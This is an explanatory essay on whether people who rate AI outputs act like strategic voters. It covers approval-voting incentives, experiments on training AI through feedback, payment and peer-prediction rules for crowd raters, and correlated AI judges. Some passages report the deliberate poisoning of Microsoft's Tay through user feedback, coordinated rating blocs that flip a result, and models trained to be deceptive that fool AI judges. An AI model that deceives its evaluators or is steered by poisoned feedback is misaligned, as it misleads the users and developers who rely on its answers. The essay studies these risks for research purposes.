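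The pure form of the rule, applied to approval ballots, would give options with 6, 4 and 3 approvals chances of 46, 31 and 23 percent. Voters would still have to decide how many options to approve. In an example from Wolitzky, one voter values four options at 5, 2, 0 and 0, and a second values them at 0, 0, 2 and 5. If the second voter approves only their favourite, the first does better by approving one option than two, with an expected value of 2.5 instead of 2.33. If the second approves their top two, the first does better by approving two as well, with an expected value of 1.75 instead of 1.67. All these ballots are sincere, but the first voter's best ballot depends on how the second votes.

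In the ideal case from earlier sections, a trained language model meets the first of the two conditions. Training multiplies an output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(β*r*). Let *r* be the approval rate among *N* raters. One more approval then multiplies the output's odds against every other output by e^(β/*N*) and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. The new lottery is therefore a mixture of the old lottery and the approved output, so a rater gains by approving the output if they like it better than the old lottery.

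With three or more outputs, it fails the second. When *N* is large, the gain from approving output *i* is approximately

(β/*N*) *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives output *i*, *u*ᵢ is the output's value to the rater, and *ū* is the average value of the model's answers to them. The factor *p*ᵢ means that an approval does more for an output that is already common. Suppose a rater values three outputs at 10, 8 and 0, and the model gives them 1, 60 and 39 percent of the time. The average value is 4.9. Approving the second choice helps the rater about 36 times as much as approving the favourite, so a rater with time for only one rating should spend it on the second choice.

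A rater who can approve any number of outputs doesn't face this trade-off. If they know how the others vote, the first condition alone guarantees that their best ballot is sincere. They do best by approving every output that is better than what the model would otherwise give them on average. Regular users can estimate that average from experience, without knowing anyone else's ratings. In this ideal case, a simple form of rating by liking is close to the best response.

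But a rater who is unsure how others vote may still do better with an insincere ballot. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 50% chance that the model will end up giving A and B equally often, and a 50% chance that it will end up giving C and D equally often. Under the formula, his best ballot is then to approve A and C, just as in the election where he was unsure which pair was ahead.

Reward models also generalise, so approving one output raises the scores of similar ones and changes the odds among the outputs the rater didn't approve. A rater might therefore approve a short answer they dislike to make other answers shorter, and the model would no longer meet even the first condition. It would also fail that condition if the developer made it always give its highest-scoring answer, because most single approvals would then have no effect.

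### One rater among thousands

Strategyproofness rules out even a tiny gain from misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a weaker standard, under which no rater can gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. The weaker standard is more useful for judging whether a rater has enough reason to misreport.

The chatbot data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used came from 2,387 people. If 2,387 raters judged the same two outputs, which the model would otherwise give equally often, one approval would change an output's approval rate by about 0.04 percentage points. With β at 10, the output's probability would rise from 50 to about 50.1 percent, which would change roughly one answer in 950. Someone who asks a hundred such questions a year would get a different answer about once a decade.

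The gain from misreporting is even smaller, because the two answers may be almost equally good. If Omar values them at 10 and 7 and withholds approval from the second, he improves the average answer by about 0.003, which is hardly worth the effort of working out which ballot is best.

This estimate assumes that everyone rates the same outputs, but in practice different raters see different ones. If only 20 people judge answers on a specialised topic, one extra approval can raise an output's probability from 50 to 62 percent under the same assumptions. Some people also supply far more ratings than others. A person who provides 5 percent of all ratings has about as much influence as 120 average raters.

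The value of a small change also depends on who benefits. If a model answers a million questions a day about which product to buy, changing one answer in 950 would give a company about a thousand extra recommendations a day. The company wouldn't need to predict how others vote, because it would already know which answers to approve.

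## How people behave when they know their feedback trains an algorithm

The argument's second premise is that people who rate AI outputs are in a similar position to voters. This is most plausible for ordinary users and for members of the public whom developers invite to take part because, unlike many paid workers, they have no employer checking their ratings.

### Users and public panels compared with voters

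| | Voters in the paid experiments | Chatbot users | Invited members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know of others' choices | Running totals or earlier results | Almost nothing | Sometimes what others have proposed |
| What they stand to gain | Money that depends on the winner | Slightly better answers later | A model closer to their views |
| How often they choose | Several elections in one sitting | Whenever they like, for as long as they use the product | Usually once, on many items |
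| What they judge | Who should win | The answer in front of them | Answers, or rules for a future model |

Users know least about how other users rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect each person's ratings separately and don't show anyone else's. In their May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, about 80 percent did not report sharing feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else, and the rest mostly used social media. A user who wanted to work out a best response to the other ratings would have very little information about them.

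In the same survey, 76 percent of respondents had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and about half of those people did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. Typical users probably rate much less often, since Cooper and Zafiroglu sought people who had given feedback, and Meta's users seldom added hearts. A small group of keen users may therefore supply a large share of the ratings.

These users get plenty of practice, but they rarely find out what effect their choices had, unlike the voters in the Paris experiment. Of the 152 people in the ChatGPT survey who had sent written comments, only 11 percent reported any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half had no opinion on whether the company had addressed their reasons for writing.

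Some users think about how their feedback will affect the future model. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked those 152 people about their latest comment, the top reason was to contribute to AI development. Raising social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. People who write comments have probably thought more about the effects of their feedback than people who just click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the answers may not apply to most ratings.

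Even people with clear views about how AI should behave may not express them when they rate single answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated preferences with their ratings of AI answers in the PRISM dataset. People's priorities matched the qualities they perceived in answers, but the average match with text measures meant to capture those qualities was close to zero. Length was an exception, since people who made requests about length weighted it accordingly in their ratings.

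Organizers of public panels can ask participants directly about the future model. In Anthropic's experiment with public principles, participants cast an average of about 38 votes each. The statements others had proposed gave them some idea of what those people wanted, so they were better informed than chatbot users but much less informed than voters who see running totals.

### Turning down money to train an AI

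Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis have used the ultimatum game to study how people behave when they know an AI will learn from their choices. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent.

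*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two of these experiments. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people, with offers of $1 to $6. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 percent of what they had earned in it. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, with a larger bonus at stake. These participants rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the 103 who were told nothing about training.

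People who expected to meet the AI they trained might have rejected unfair offers to earn more in the later session. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that the AI they trained would meet only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five studies. They also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but people who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. Habits people form while training an AI can therefore persist after the training ends, and later data from the same people may not show how they would have behaved if they had never trained an AI.

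Rejecting a $3 offer cost a participant only 15 cents if the researchers picked that round, or about 0.6 cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so they might do less to teach the AI if rejecting offers cost them more. Participants also saw a reminder on the screen in every training round that an AI would learn from their choice. A chatbot user who sees no such reminder may not think about training.

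It is also unclear what the participants were trying to achieve. The researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

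The follow-up study *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes teaching fairness from planning for profit. In this study, the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants were told that it would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Someone planning ahead for money would accept every offer, because that earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. But across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers.

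Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. This fits with research such as *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, which links accepting unfair offers to slower, more analytical thinking. But the choices alone can't show how people made them. Someone might decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers, even at their own expense. Either way, the participants were not working out which feedback would earn them the most.

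### Likes on a music player

The ultimatum game has no like button. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran an experiment closer to everyday ratings, using a music player they had built. They begin with a model of two types of user. A naive user who sees item *z* chooses the response *b* with the highest immediate benefit, *U*(*z*, *b*). A strategic user chooses responses to maximise the expected total

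*U*(*z*₁, *b*₁) + *U*(*z*₂, *b*₂) + … + *U*(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ),

knowing that early responses influence which items come later.

Suppose someone enjoys a cat video, worth 3 to them. If they press like, they expect the next ten videos to be about cats too, each worth only 1. If they don't, they expect a mixture worth 2 each. Including the first video, the total is 13 if they press like and 23 if they don't, so a strategic user doesn't press like despite enjoying the video.

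The model makes two predictions that an experiment can test. Strategic users should change their behaviour if they learn something new about how the algorithm works, and also if they learn that their behaviour will affect what they receive later. Naive users should not change their behaviour in either case.

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people and analysed the data from 657 of them. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the researchers would use the study to find out what music the general population likes. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. The player actually chose every song in these sessions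 at random, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

The group that heard about likes used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for the group that heard about listening time (the paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9). People who got no information fell in between. The promise of personal recommendations added an average of 3.6 likes and dislikes. People who expected recommendations also skipped more songs in the first five seconds, apparently to get through more music and give more feedback.

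Some participants may have pressed the buttons more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who were told only about listening time used the buttons less, even though their instructions didn't mention buttons. The effects appeared among both participants over 35 and younger ones.

However, people who click more may still be approving only what they like. A participant who likes eight songs but usually doesn't bother to say so may press the button eight times after learning that it counts. The averages show that people adjust how much feedback they give according to their beliefs about the algorithm, but they don't show how often people approve something they dislike.

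The evidence of false ratings comes from a post-experiment survey that asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk music. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts.

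About 47 percent of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. It also counts browsing privately to hide an interest, which involves no false rating.

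People's descriptions of their own decisions can be unreliable too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's feedback to AI on moral questions changes over time, compares participants' accounts of their decisions with the factors that predicted those decisions. Some participants relied on very few factors but reported that more had mattered. Similarly, someone who sincerely says they train their feed may do so only occasionally.

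### Steering an algorithm without predicting other raters

These studies make it necessary to ask separately whether people rate by something other than simple liking and whether they respond to what they expect others to do. Voting theory usually treats these two questions together.

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot what it thinks of her short story, and she enjoys the reply, which praises every paragraph. If she rates by plain liking, she presses thumbs-up. But she may press thumbs-down because she wants blunter criticism next time. She is then steering the model, even though she hasn't considered other users. To find a best response in the voting sense, she would also have to estimate how others rate such replies and how much difference her own rating would make.

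A voter who wants to influence an election has to consider which candidates are likely to tie. But a rating usually has a small effect whatever other people do, so Nadia can expect her thumbs-down to push the model slightly in the direction she wants without predicting how others will rate. Similarly, someone trying to shape a personal music feed has to guess how the algorithm works, but not what other listeners will do.

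The second premise is therefore only partly true. Users are even less able than voters to respond to other people's choices, but incomplete information about other raters doesn't stop them from rating by something other than liking, because they can try to influence the algorithm instead. Some research on the design of training systems assumes raters who are more calculating than Nadia or the Blink-182 fan. For instance, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) sets out to counter workers who misreport to gain influence or pay.

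Whether steering is insincere depends on what the person is judging. Nadia's thumbs-down misrepresents how much she enjoyed this reply but accurately reflects what she wants from future ones. If the developer wants to know what she wants in future, her rating is more useful than a sincere thumbs-up would have been. But the developer sees only the click. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tries a new algorithm and finds that people press like more often. Users may be enjoying the recommendations more, or enjoying them less and pressing like to push the algorithm in another direction.

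Steering can also go wrong. The Blink-182 fan wanted more punk, but a thumbs-up counts in favor of everything about the song, including whatever the fan hated. On a personal feed, this mistake affects the fan, who can correct it later, but in a shared reward model the same false approval slightly raises the score of similar outputs for everyone.

### Whether a shared model removes the incentive

Music feeds are a limited guide to AI training because each feed is personal. A listener who presses like may hear the difference in the next few songs, while a chatbot user's thumbs-up is one rating among perhaps millions used to train a model that everyone shares. Few people would try to shape that model for their own benefit if they understood how little effect they could have.

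The music experiment gives this objection some support. People who thought their data would only help show what the general population likes used the buttons less than people who expected personal recommendations. The promise of personal recommendations led frequent users of music platforms, who probably cared more about recommendations, to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for other people.

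But the effect of learning which behaviour counted didn't clearly depend on the promise of recommendations. Participants who wouldn't get personal recommendations also used the buttons differently when told that likes mattered. This surprised Cen and colleagues, since a purely self-interested listener would care how the algorithm works only if it was going to recommend something to them.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested the effect of diluted influence directly. Each participant made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, who had no say. An algorithm then learned from such choices and made a 31st decision, which determined half of what the pair earned. The researchers varied whose choices the algorithm learned from. The table shows how often participants took the option that was better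 for themselves when the other option was better for their partner:

| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Only the participant's, for their own pair | 66.0% |
| Only the participant's, for another pair | 68.5% |
| The participant's and one other person's | 80.1% |
| The participant's and 99 other people's | 80.3% |

Participants were more selfish when they shared the training with others. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people felt less responsible when their choices were only part of the data, and they compare this with the powerlessness that individual voters may feel. A weaker effect on participants' own future earnings doesn't seem to explain the result, because those who trained an algorithm only for another pair couldn't affect their own future earnings, yet behaved much like those with full control.

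Sharing the training with one other person changed behaviour as much as sharing it with 99. If people respond to whether they share the training and not to the size of their share, they might not be much more indifferent when a model has a million raters than when it has two. But that is a long way to extrapolate from about 30 decision-makers per group, most of them students. The results later appeared in a journal as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025).

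Dilution could help or harm ratings. In Klockmann's game, participants who stopped caring about the algorithm could earn money by choosing selfishly. A chatbot user gains nothing immediate from a false thumbs-up, so a user who stops caring about the model may simply rate by liking, as the argument assumes. But that user would also lose Nadia's reason for rejecting flattery. Users who feel powerless may also stop rating, and people with stronger motives would then supply a larger share of the data.

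The experiment also provides limited evidence on whether people adjust to one another. After making their choices, participants in the last three groups predicted what the algorithm would do in several cases, given the people who had trained it. Those who expected more selfishness were more selfish themselves, whereas someone who wanted a generous algorithm and was trying to offset a selfish trainer would be more generous. In the group that shared the training with one other person, each additional selfish prediction, out of three, was associated with a 7.6 percentage point increase in selfish choices. In the group that shared it with 99 others, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. This doesn't prove imitation, because people may have assumed that others were like themselves, but it gives no sign of the offsetting that a best response would often require.

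Other evidence conflicts on whether people will make an effort for a model that only others will use. Treiman's participants did so at a small cost. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, a companion study by Klockmann's team, found that participants who learned their choices would train an algorithm for later participants changed their behaviour only when the algorithm could harm them too. The results may differ because rejecting an insulting offer is satisfying in itself, whereas giving money away is not. The stakes also differed, with a few cents at stake for Treiman's participants, while those in Klockmann's main experiment earned about 14 euros on average.

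### Public consultations and political aims

The organisers of a public panel tell its members that their answers will affect a future model. Treiman's evidence suggests that people in this position may set a stricter standard for an AI than they follow themselves. This is hardly manipulation when the organisers have asked how an AI should behave, but it means that people's panel votes can differ from their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot even when they answer honestly both times.

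People also differ about what an AI should learn. Treiman called it encouraging that participants wanted to teach fairness, but added that "other people might have different agendas". In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. To do this, the users didn't need to predict one another's behaviour or gain anything from the finished product.

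Political motives are harder to recognise in ordinary ratings. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, each side gave much higher approval to answers that took its own view. A participant who wanted to push a model to the right could produce the same ratings as one who found the conservative answers better. What partisans like already reflects their politics, so they often have no reason to misreport it. They do have a reason when they like an answer that hurts their side, such as a fair and well-written summary of the opposing case.

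Cooper and Zafiroglu would like companies to replace some of this isolated feedback with discussion among users and other affected groups, partly so that people can change their minds. Participants would also learn what the others think, which chatbot users don't know and would need to know to rate strategically. But the approval experiments suggest that few people would use this information to work out their most advantageous rating, and people in open Doodle polls seemed to care more about looking cooperative. Conformity may therefore be a greater risk than careful strategy in a panel that deliberates, at least among members who have no campaign to promote.

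## Paid raters: instructions, checks and payment rules

Paid raters often have to apply written criteria instead of saying what they like. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from workers who received definitions of "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" and judged whether online comments fitted them. A worker might find a comment funny and still have to mark it as offensive.

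Paid raters also have less reason than voters to care about the result. Their income depends on how many tasks they finish and whether they pass the employer's checks, so they may put in little effort or give whatever answer they think the checker expects.

### Why careless rating is hard to detect

Inattention can ruin a large share of paid work. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how people and language models interpret the word "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers. They still had to pay everyone, so the cost of 100 usable answers rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

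Those questions had better and worse answers. When raters choose between two AI outputs, an unusual choice may be careless or may reflect an unusual taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers a share *η* of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful rater would choose the first output with probability *p* and an expert would choose it with probability *p*ₑ, the rater and the expert agree with probability

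½ + 2*η*(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½).

If both probabilities are 95 percent, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time, and one who always tosses a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. If both are 60 percent, the careful rater agrees only 52 percent of the time, so an employer would need many checks to tell the two apart. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked answers per rater. An employer who can afford that many expert judgments could have the experts do the rating.

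They suggest showing some comparisons twice instead. Careful raters should usually repeat their choice, whatever their taste, while raters who choose at random will do so only half the time. But this assumes that careless raters answer at random, and someone who always picks the longer output without reading either would be perfectly consistent.

### Test questions with known answers

Employers can also hide test questions among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions need nearly certain answers and must look like the rest of the work. They find these questions by picking the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the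 time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

The researchers gave test questions to 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Some were real comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then compared people who had passed every test question with people who had failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining work was larger when the test questions were real comparisons.

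A rater who knows there is a bonus for passing can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. If effort were fixed, the role of luck in passing would shrink exponentially as the employer added test questions. When the rater adjusts their effort, quadrupling the number of questions only reduces the role of luck to a little under half. Liu and colleagues calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a bonus rising steadily with the score works better than a single pass mark.

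These tests catch inattention, but they cover only comparisons that most people would answer the same way. They also give raters with unusual tastes a reason to hide those tastes. If a rater can't tell which comparisons are tests, it is safest to give the conventional answer whenever there seems to be one.

### A payment rule for approval-style answers

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) presents a payment rule for tasks in which workers should mark every option they think may be correct. This preserves partial knowledge. Suppose one worker thinks a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could name only one animal, they might answer "leopard" and "jaguar". If they mark both possibilities, "cheetah" gets two approvals and the others get one each.

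Without a suitable payment rule, workers could mark everything and collect their money. Shah and colleagues therefore mix in test questions with known answers. Let *a* be the base pay, *b* the largest possible bonus, and *w* the number of wrong options the worker marks across all the test questions. The payment is

- *a* + *b*(1 − *ρ*)^*w* if the worker marks the correct option on every test question
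- *a* if the worker leaves the correct option unmarked on any of them.

Each wrong mark thus cuts the remaining bonus by a fixed share *ρ*, and a single missing correct answer removes it entirely.

Suppose there is one test question with four options, a maximum bonus of $1, and a *ρ* of 0.2. A worker thinks the animal is a cheetah with 70 percent probability and a leopard with 30 percent. The worker's choices have these values:

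| Worker marks | Chance of including the correct answer | Bonus if included | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 70% | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Cheetah, leopard | 100% | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 100% | $0.64 | $0.64 |
| All four animals | 100% | $0.51 | $0.51 |

The worker does best by marking exactly the two animals that seem possible. With three test questions, a worker who marked everything would earn only about 13 percent of the bonus.

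The guarantee depends on what Shah and colleagues call the "coarse beliefs" assumption, that a worker gives every option a probability of either zero or more than *ρ*. The employer must know a suitable *ρ*, which must be less than one divided by the number of options so that a worker with no idea can still mark them all. Shah and colleagues justify the assumption with psychological research suggesting that people distinguish only a few levels of magnitude.

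Every payment rule needs an assumption like this. A worker who is certain of the answer must earn less by marking a second option, or they would have no reason to leave it out. But then a worker who gives the second option a one-in-a-million chance will also leave it out, because marking it would lower their expected pay. Shah and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, their rule is the only one that rewards exactly the right marks while paying as little as possible to someone who marks everything.

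The rule still gives sensible incentives if beliefs are finer than this. Workers should mark options from the most likely down, and stop when the next one would make up no more than a share *ρ* of the total probability marked. If the worker above thought a cheetah 85 percent likely and a leopard 15 percent, marking only the cheetah would be worth 85 cents and marking both 80 cents.

Shah and colleagues ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with more than 200 workers, who identified languages, animals or textures. More than 40 percent of responses selected two or three options. Workers under the new rule differed significantly from those who marked several options for a fixed bonus. However, the test combined the number of options marked with the correctness of the answer, so this difference alone doesn't show that the rule made people more honest.

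Under this rule, a worker's pay doesn't depend on what other workers mark, so the worker has no reason to predict their answers. Voting by liking is similar in this respect. But this rule asks workers to mark what they believe is true, and the employer must know the correct answers to some of the questions. There is no correct answer to which of two jokes is funnier. If the employer names one anyway, raters earn more by guessing the employer's taste.

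### Pay for agreeing with other raters

When an employer has no correct answer to check against, it can compare raters with one another. In the simplest scheme, which *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) analyses, a rater earns money if their answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. This can encourage honest answers when most people know the right one, but it may not do so for matters of taste.

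Suppose Lena is paid 10 cents whenever her approval or rejection of an output matches another rater's. She likes one output but expects only 30 percent of the other raters to approve it, so approving it would earn her 3 cents on average and rejecting it 7 cents. The payment rule gives her a reason to reject an output she likes, even though she doesn't care what the model learns.

The payment gives Lena a reason to think about other raters, which someone following a liking heuristic doesn't do. She wants to match their ratings, whereas a strategic voter wants to change the result. If 30 of 100 raters like the output and all of them reason as Lena does, its approval rate falls from 30 percent to zero. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018), a broader version of this scheme can at best bring out the understanding that workers share.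 Raters could also agree every time by approving every output without reading it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rules pay raters based on other people's answers but aim to make honest answers earn the most. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a well-known version by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which rewards two raters for agreeing about the same item and subtracts a penalty for agreement between their answers to different items. Raters who approve everything gain nothing, because their answers to different items agree just as often.

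The penalty can also remove Lena's reason to hide her opinion. Suppose other raters approve 20 percent of outputs in general, but 30 percent of the ones she likes. Her possible ratings then have these scores:

| Lena's rating | Chance of agreement on this output | Chance of agreement on a different output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 30% | 20% | +0.10 |
| Reject | 70% | 80% | −0.10 |

The rater should approve the output, even though she expects most people to reject it, because others are more likely to approve it than a typical output.

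But if Lena loves puns and knows that other raters approve only 10 percent of outputs containing them, she scores −0.10 for approving such an output and +0.10 for rejecting it. The rule therefore rewards an honest minority opinion only when that opinion makes agreement more likely than usual, and a rater who knows that their taste differs from everyone else's still gains by hiding it.

Under peer prediction, honest answers pay best only if the other raters are honest too. Under early rules, raters could earn more by all giving uninformative answers, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), and researchers later designed rules to prevent this. When Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in 2014, participants soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).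 *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that they answered truthfully more often when their pay was fixed.

This result favours not tying pay to the ratings, since people with nothing to gain often answered honestly. But the experiment used a very simple game, so it doesn't show that raters on fixed pay would read two long AI outputs carefully.

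### Versions for AI feedback

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise choices. Suppose Lena says that output A is better than output B. The developer finds one rater who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. Lena earns a bonus if the first rater preferred C to B and pays a penalty if the second preferred C to A. If A is good and B is poor, C will probably beat B and lose to A, so Lena can expect to earn more by answering honestly.

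The proof assumes that all raters share one underlying order of quality, with some random error. It also assumes strong transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Real preferences for types of sushi don't fit these assumptions perfectly, but Chen and colleagues found that the rule still gave people more incentive to report them honestly than to misreport them. The preferences of a group with opposed political views would fit a single order much less well.

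Other researchers apply peer prediction to the AI models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model's answer if it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models answered. For each pair of answers, the score is

log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

If seeing the first answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 20 to 40 percent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. An uninformative answer leaves the probability unchanged and scores zero.

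Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had earlier been trained to be less truthful. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert model had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

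The basic guarantee requires all the models to start from the same expectations about one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that it holds approximately without this condition if there are enough models and experts drawn from the same varied population. But it guarantees only honest reporting, so models that share a mistake can all score well by repeating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payment rules for human raters are often unworkable outside theory.

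### Raters who ask a chatbot

Paid raters can now save effort by using chatbots. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed them, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The paper also cites earlier research in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions.

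The researchers who noticed AI use relied mainly on writing style and suspiciously fast work. A thumbs-up rating contains no writing to examine, so AI use is harder to detect in ratings, and these figures don't show how common it is there. Copying a chatbot can also defeat the checks described above, because two raters who copy the same chatbot will often agree with each other, and a chatbot will usually get easy test questions right.

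Zhang and colleagues propose a form of peer prediction that accounts for this. The developer first asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answers. Within each group, a rater's score rises when their answer matches another rater's answer to the same question, and falls when it matches another rater's answer to a different question. Someone who copies the chatbot gives much the same answer throughout a group, so the gains and losses cancel. Raters who notice differences between the questions that the chatbot missed can still earn a positive score.

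A test of the new method used 10,461 comparisons of AI outputs, with simulated cheaters replacing some of the human raters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. When one real rater and one cheater were picked at random, the new method gave the real rater the higher score 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for ordinary peer prediction and 65 percent for simple agreement. In less favourable mixtures of cheaters, the figure for simple agreement fell to 40 percent, so cheaters usually outscored real raters.

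In this test, the developer and the cheaters used the same chatbot. When they use different chatbots, the developer's answers often fail to account for the cheaters' agreement with other people. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method may not catch someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with a chatbot's answer.

### AI judges in place of people

Many developers avoid these problems by openly using an AI model as the rater. On some tasks, AI models agree with careful human judgment more closely than crowd workers do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 Americans each classified 20 texts from earlier studies. AI models agreed with the original human coders more than these participants did, on both easy and difficult tasks.

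An AI judge isn't paid and has no reason to guess what other judges will answer. But different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. On a test of pairwise preferences, the correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth about two votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.3. For identical copies that always make the same errors, *φ* is 1 and the whole panel is worth a single vote.

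Kohli estimates that human panels of similar size are equivalent to four to six independent votes on tests of reasoning about language, compared with two to two and a half for the AI panel. On one of these tests, when all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and an independent one.

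*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, found a similar pattern: 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The two studies differ on whether a panel beats its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did, but on Kohli's preference test the best single judge was right 95.5 percent of the time and the panel 92.7 percent. However, an employer can identify the best judge only by checking its answers against known correct ones.

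Mistakes that human raters make for unrelated reasons partly cancel out in an approval rate, but a mistake that AI judges share pushes all their ratings the same way. Human raters who secretly copy one chatbot also share its mistakes. If 300 of 1,000 raters copy it, one chatbot error can change an output's approval rate by up to 30 percentage points.

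## What an organised minority can do when most raters are sincere

Suppose 1,000 people rate two outputs, A and B, and everyone approves whatever they like:

| Raters | What they like | What they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Only A | A |
| 120 | Both, but A more | A and B |
| 80 | Both, but B more | A and B |
| 300 | Only B | B |
| 160 | Neither | Nothing |

A has 540 approvals and B has 500. Then 41 more raters join, all of whom have agreed to approve only B. B now has 541 approvals and overtakes A, although the new raters make up less than 4 percent of the enlarged pool.

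The sincere raters could easily reverse this. If just two of the 120 who like both but prefer A stopped approving B, A would lead again:

| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 sincere raters | 540 | 500 |
| The 41 join | 540 | 541 |
| Two raters who prefer A drop B | 540 | 539 |
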